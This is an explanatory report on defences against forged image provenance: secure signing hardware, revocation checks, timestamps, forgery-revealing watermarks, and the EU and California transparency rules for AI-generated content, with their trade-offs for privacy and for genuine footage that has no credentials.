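Picture editors who rely on a validator could catch more forged credentials if it were stricter. Most of the proposed defences would make forgery harder, but stricter checks also reject some genuine files and can reveal what people view, including people who have good reason to keep it private. Few of these defences have been tested under realistic conditions.

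### Protecting the device that signs

Young and colleagues write that a signing device needs protected storage for the secret key, such as a dedicated chip, so that nobody can copy the key. It also needs a protected program that assembles and signs the manifest, so that other software can't use the key to sign something else. Engineers can build both with existing technology, but neither would have stopped Nikon's camera from signing another camera's picture. The path from the sensor to the signing program therefore needs protection too.

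How hard this is depends on the device. A modern phone isolates apps from one another and from the phone's owner, and it can report cryptographically whether the expected signing program is running unmodified. A laptop's owner, however, can usually replace or alter any program on it. Young and colleagues think securing laptops would require redesigning most applications, and perhaps also allowing only approved programs to sign and barring statements typed by users. The press photographer could then not put her own caption in the manifest. Cheap cameras may also lack the secure chips found in expensive ones.

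The study gives engineering arguments for secure hardware but doesn't measure how many forgeries it would stop. Buchanan's fake Pixel photograph shows that even a phone app with the conformance program's highest rating can sign a fake. Secure hardware should still reduce forgery, because defeating a phone's security takes more skill than copying an unprotected key.

Signing on a company's own servers is safer still, but the photographer has to be online. Young and colleagues accept that this is impractical or undesirable in many high-risk situations, including places with unreliable internet access.

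### Security levels and audits

A validator that reports every trusted signature in the same way hides large differences in security between devices. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification lets a certificate reflect how secure the signing device is, so a validator could present a laptop's signature more cautiously than a protected phone's. However, this gives viewers another detail to misunderstand. If one platform hides manifests with a low security level and another shows them without a warning, the same picture will seem trustworthy only on the second. Young and colleagues suggest disclaimers, but want research on whether disclaimers help users.

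The levels can also make a successful forgery more harmful, because a fake signed at the highest level is more persuasive than one signed with no stated level.

Golaszewski and colleagues want independent security audits of certified products, because the conformance program relies largely on what companies report about themselves. An audit that tested one file with a revoked certificate would probably have exposed the two certified validators that failed to report Nikon's revocation. The researchers don't estimate the cost of audits, which would presumably delay updates and burden small developers most, some of whom make the free validators the public uses.

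### The dispute over revocation checks

A compulsory revocation check would have stopped validators from accepting the Nikon fake after the company revoked the certificate. C2PA made the online check optional partly to protect privacy, since the certificate's issuer can record each query. The risk is greater for a journalist who examines footage of police violence in an authoritarian country, because the government might force the issuer to hand over its record of her query.

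Her validator could get the information in three ways:

| Method | What the issuer learns about the viewer | How current the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the issuer about the certificate | Her internet address, the certificate and the time | Current |
| Read an answer that the signing program stored in the manifest | Nothing | As old as the stored answer |
| Download the issuer's full list of revoked certificates | That she downloaded the list | As old as the last download |

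C2PA favours stored answers, while Golaszewski and colleagues favour the full list of revoked certificates. They are right that downloading the list reveals much less than sending a query, but its size matters on a slow or expensive connection. A validator that downloads the list once a day can keep accepting a newly revoked certificate for up to a day, which may be long enough for a fake about breaking news to spread.

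A compulsory check needs a rule for when it can't be completed. Accepting the file lets a forger benefit from any outage, but refusing it means genuine files fail whenever the issuer's server is down. Young and colleagues include attacks that make a validation service unavailable in their list of threats to these systems, and warn that such an attack could precede a time-sensitive disinformation campaign. A downloaded list is less affected by outages because the validator already has a recent copy.

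Compulsory checks would also enforce the issuer's mistakes and compromises. For example, Nikon revoked honest photographers' certificates along with the rest. Some validators still accept those photographers' work because checks are optional, but they would have to reject it if checks were compulsory.

### Timestamps and consistent answers

Golaszewski and colleagues say that evidence of the time would resist the replacement they demonstrated if the signature protected it. Their design has not had a public trial, and it can't help much when a camera is offline, because the camera then has to rely on its own clock or get an outside timestamp later.

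A late timestamp proves only that a picture existed by a certain date. That can still expose a false claim: if the five-year-old flood picture got a timestamp in its first week, nobody could have taken it this morning. But if nobody signed the picture until today, today's timestamp doesn't rule out that it is five years old.

The analysis also recommends that C2PA require consistent results from validators. This would probably make validators less tolerant of unfamiliar elements. If they all had to reject files with elements they don't recognise, instead of ignoring those elements, more legitimate files would fail. An error in the shared rules would also affect every validator, so there would be no differing result to reveal it.

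### Joint checks and access to detectors

Checking an image's signed manifest and watermark together, as Nemecek and colleagues did, can catch an AI image whose manifest hides its origin, but only if companies share their watermark detectors. Sharing the detectors more widely also makes it easier for forgers to test their fakes against them.

The same problem affects detectors that analyse the picture itself. Young and colleagues advise companies to give trusted partners limited access and to withhold confidence scores, because the scores help an attacker learn how the detector works. They report that training a detector on deliberately manipulated images reduced the success rate of one kind of attack from 41% to 2%. This result comes from Microsoft's own experiments, and the company expects the training to stop mainly less sophisticated attackers.

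Withholding scores disadvantages honest users. A reporter who sees only "real" or "fake" can't tell a borderline result from a high-confidence one, or calculate how much the result should change her mind. A small newspaper may not qualify as a trusted partner.

### Watermarks that reveal forgery

*Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduced a watermark in November meant to expose attempts to copy it onto other pictures. With an ordinary watermark, a detector that rejects a forgery usually reports only that it found no watermark, so the company never learns that someone is attacking its system.

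The Tripwire-WM system ties the watermark to what the picture shows. The generator makes a draft, computes a compact code for its content and hides that code in the final picture along with the watermark. A verifier later compares the code with the picture being checked. If somebody has transferred the watermark from a generated portrait to a real photograph of Mill Street, the code and the photograph won't match, and the verifier reports a forgery. If heavy processing has damaged the code, the verifier reports that it can't verify the picture, rather than reporting a forgery.

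The researchers tested Tripwire-WM on a standard set of captioned pictures, assuming that the forger had the company's image model. When forgers added a watermark to an existing picture, Tripwire-WM accepted none of the forgeries and reported all of them, while SemBind, an earlier forgery-resistant watermark, accepted up to 55.0%. When forgers reused a watermark in a newly generated picture, Tripwire-WM accepted at most 1.8%, compared with up to 46.2% for SemBind. Tripwire-WM still accepted at least 99% of genuine watermarked images, at a false-positive rate of one in a million.

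Separate forgery alarms did much worse. One caught only 19.7% to 24.0% of the newly generated forgeries. Because it also raised an alert on at least 96.8% of genuine watermarked images after they were blurred, a newsroom would soon learn to ignore it.

Tripwire-WM mainly protects real photographs from false AI marks. It does little to stop a generated picture from passing as a photograph, because a deceiver with that aim wants no AI watermark. It could help indirectly with joint checks, where a reviewer who finds both a camera's manifest and an AI watermark on a picture has to decide which is wrong. Evidence that somebody forged the watermark would often settle the question.

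The generator has to produce every picture twice, which takes more computation. The verifier also needs the company's secret key, its image model and the secret program that computes the code. The results depend on the assumption that forgers can't submit pictures to the verifier, so they may not hold for a public website such as Google's SynthID Detector.

### Showing less to the public

Microsoft advises public tools to consider showing only high-confidence results. A tool that did so would exclude even a recompressed copy of the press photographer's picture. Displaying the newspaper's stored record beside such copies would give viewers a useful lead, but it would also put the newspaper's name beside a copy with a body added to the water.

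People learn less when a tool hides its weaker results. Someone viewing an honest copy gets no result, even though the tool has found evidence that the newspaper published something very similar. Young and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want forensic investigators to have access to the weaker results. They argue that journalists and civil society groups are less likely to over-rely on these results because they use them as one part of a longer investigation. This is sensible, but it leaves out members of the public who investigate pictures in their spare time.

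In an experiment by Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, notices about incomplete or invalid records led some people to doubt honest media, which offers some support for showing less. But the experiment did not test Microsoft's rule, and Young and colleagues leave user studies to later work.

When a tool does show a result, the study recommends marking the edited area and, where possible, including thumbnails of the source pictures, so that viewers don't dismiss a real photograph because of a trivial AI edit. But if a photographer has blurred a witness's face, a clear thumbnail of the unedited picture would reveal it, so she needs a way to leave the thumbnail out.

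### What viewers can do

A viewer can look for a picture's original source with a reverse image search, which finds other copies online, or with lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what other sources say about it. These methods can expose the five-year-old photograph of Mill Street, which may pass every technical check because it is genuine. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, by Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), notes that such methods can be effective but take time and mental effort for every picture. A picture editor can make that effort more easily than someone scrolling through a feed. Finding no earlier copy proves little, because a new fake won't have one either.

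Confirming a message through a separate channel works best against impersonation. An employee who gets an unusual payment order on a video call can phone the finance chief on a number the company already has on file. The fraudsters would then have to control the phone line as well as the video call. Arup's employee discovered the fraud by checking with head office, but only after making 15 transfers. *The Generative AI Paradox* argues that a firm's normal controls fail when staff treat a familiar face or voice as verification.

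No published trial appears to have measured how much fraud such callbacks prevent, and the case for them is based on logic and individual incidents. They delay urgent payments and require junior staff to question apparent orders from senior staff, so a company has to make them routine if they are to happen reliably. They are less useful for checking a picture from a stranger, although a reporter could phone the fire service or a shop on Mill Street.

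Training people to spot fakes is better supported by experiments. Geissler and colleagues divided 1,200 Americans among a control group and five kinds of short training: written tips on common flaws, the same tips with example pictures, a game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how image generators work. Participants then judged 15 images. Training improved recognition of fakes by up to 13 percentage points without reducing trust in real images, as some earlier training had done.

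A gain of 13 points is worthwhile, but it doesn't make judging images by eye reliable. Suppose an untrained person accepts 85% of real images and 50% of fakes (invented figures). If half the images are real, an image that this person accepts has a 63% chance of being real. If training cuts the share of accepted fakes to 37%, the chance rises to 70%. The training may also become less useful over time, because much of it teaches people to spot flaws that newer generators are likely to avoid. The participants also knew they were looking for fakes, as in most such studies.

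### The duties in European law

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI generators must mark their output in a form that software can read and make it detectable as AI-generated. Those who use AI professionally to make deepfakes must disclose it. Those who publish AI text on matters of public interest must also disclose it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility.

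The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties. A mark that only its maker can read isn't enough, because people who encounter the content must be able to check it. The marking and detection must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

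A later amendment, known as the AI Omnibus, gave generators already on the market more time, until 2 December 2026, to start marking their output, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). That deadline has passed. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

A voluntary code of practice offers a simpler way to show compliance. The law firm Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, judged the code adequate in July. In most cases, the code calls for at least two kinds of mark, which Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) describes as signed, time-stamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark.

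These duties should increase the share of AI pictures that a detector can recognise, but they leave several gaps that a deceiver can use. The European Commission says, for example, that individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and post them on social media are exempt from the duty to label them. The person who generates the Mill Street flood picture as a prank may therefore not have to label it, although the generator's provider must still mark the file. The duties cover open-source generators, but not a model released only as a component for others to build on.

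The AI Act doesn't require platforms that only pass on other people's content to mark it, but the guidelines strongly encourage them to preserve existing marks. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that the Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce systemic risks, such as harm to elections. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure, but doesn't directly require them or explain how to handle mistaken labels.

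The exemption for ordinary editing will also cause disputes. The guidelines exempt minor cropping, colour correction and the deletion of backgrounds, but not changes that affect a picture's meaning. Removing a power line from a flood scene could count as either. Genuine photographs will carry AI marks if generators mark too many such edits, but marking too few lets a deceiver pass off a significant change as a minor one.

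Article 50 also makes it harder to follow the advice to restrict access to detectors. The Commission wants detection that any third party can use, ideally on their own device. On-device detection would protect a journalist's privacy, since she would not have to upload the file. But a forger could also run the detector as often as he liked, and a daily limit like Google's would be very hard to enforce.

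### California's next stages

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026, after an amendment delayed it from January. According to Young and colleagues, it requires providers of AI generators to embed a hidden disclosure in their output, offer users a visible one and publish a free tool that detects content from their own systems. The disclosures must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" to the extent technically feasible. Young and colleagues object that current technology cannot meet this standard, since novices can remove visible marks and skilled attackers can remove hidden ones.

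The bill amending the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* adds duties for large platforms from 1 January 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from 1 January 2028. National Law Review's *California's Ongoing AI Regulation* (2026) described the same timetable in July.

| Who has the duty | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of AI generators | Mark output and make it detectable, since August 2026 (December for existing systems) | Embed a hidden disclosure, offer a visible one and provide a detection tool, since August 2026 |
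| Large platforms | Reduce systemic risks, possibly by labelling deepfakes | Detect, keep and display provenance data, from 2027 |
| Makers of recording devices | No duty under Article 50 to sign recordings | Let users include provenance data, for devices first produced for sale from 2028 |

California's rules for 2027 address a large gap in Europe's, because a signed record doesn't help viewers if the platform deletes or hides it. But Young and colleagues warn that the wording could spread insecure metadata. Platforms must look for provenance data that follows "widely adopted specifications" from an established standards body. That could include a photograph's ordinary date and location fields, which follow long-established standards but can be edited by anyone. A platform could comply by displaying a false date beside the five-year-old flood picture, and viewers might be more likely to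 believe the date because it appeared in an official provenance panel.

Microsoft helped found C2PA and has an interest in rules that favour signed records, but the technical point is sound. The law may already partly address the problem. According to the study's summary, platforms must display data that "reliably indicates" whether AI or a recording device produced the content, and a regulator could decide that unsigned metadata isn't reliable. Until one does, a cautious platform may display any metadata it finds, signed or not, to avoid breaking the law.

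Required detection tools carry a similar risk. In *California’s AI Transparency Act May Be Amended to Regulate Social Media Platforms*, Crowell & Moring warns that people could come to treat these tools as a source of truth, which capable deceivers could exploit. The law firm also says it is unclear whether each tool must recognise every company's output or only its own provider's. If each tool covers only its own provider, a user would need to try many of them. Penalties are $5,000 per violation.

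### Genuine footage without credentials

If most real pictures come to have credentials, a picture without one will look more suspicious. Suppose real and fake pictures are equally common and 1% of fakes have a forged credential. The next table shows how a viewer with no other information should judge a picture without a credential.

| Share of genuine pictures with credentials | Chance that a picture without them is genuine |
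|---|---|
| 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 5% |

As more people buy phones that attach credentials, viewers will give less credence to a bystander's real video of a police shooting if it lacks them. Their reasoning is correct on average but unfair to her. They could avoid this if they knew how common certified devices are where she filmed, but a badge in a feed doesn't tell them. Where hardly anyone owns such a device, honest videos and fakes alike will usually lack credentials, so their absence is almost no evidence of fakery.

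Stricter checks add to the problem because they cause more credentials to fail. An expired certificate, a flaw in a camera model or a low security level can count against people who did nothing wrong. Young and colleagues want secure signing on more devices, including those that work offline. They expect investigators to need other evidence when people film atrocities on devices without it.

Doubt about genuine footage also helps anyone who wants to deny what it shows, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend. *The Generative AI Paradox* argues that as fakes spread, people gain more from denying or stalling, even when an accusation is true, and that courts, newsrooms and businesses spend more to establish what happened. The paper doesn't measure these effects. In Sudan, Mubarak Ardol's claim that a genuine recording was AI-generated convinced almost nobody who replied. But Young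 and colleagues point to reports that people have used AI detector results to dismiss authentic content, so deniers may be more convincing when they can cite one.

The operator of the dam above Mill Street could discredit a genuine video without forging anything. If a resident uses an old phone to film the gates opening, he can point out that her video has no credentials and claim that any honest video would have them. A stricter validator would strengthen his argument. She would need a neighbour's video from another angle, or the dam's own records, to rebut it.
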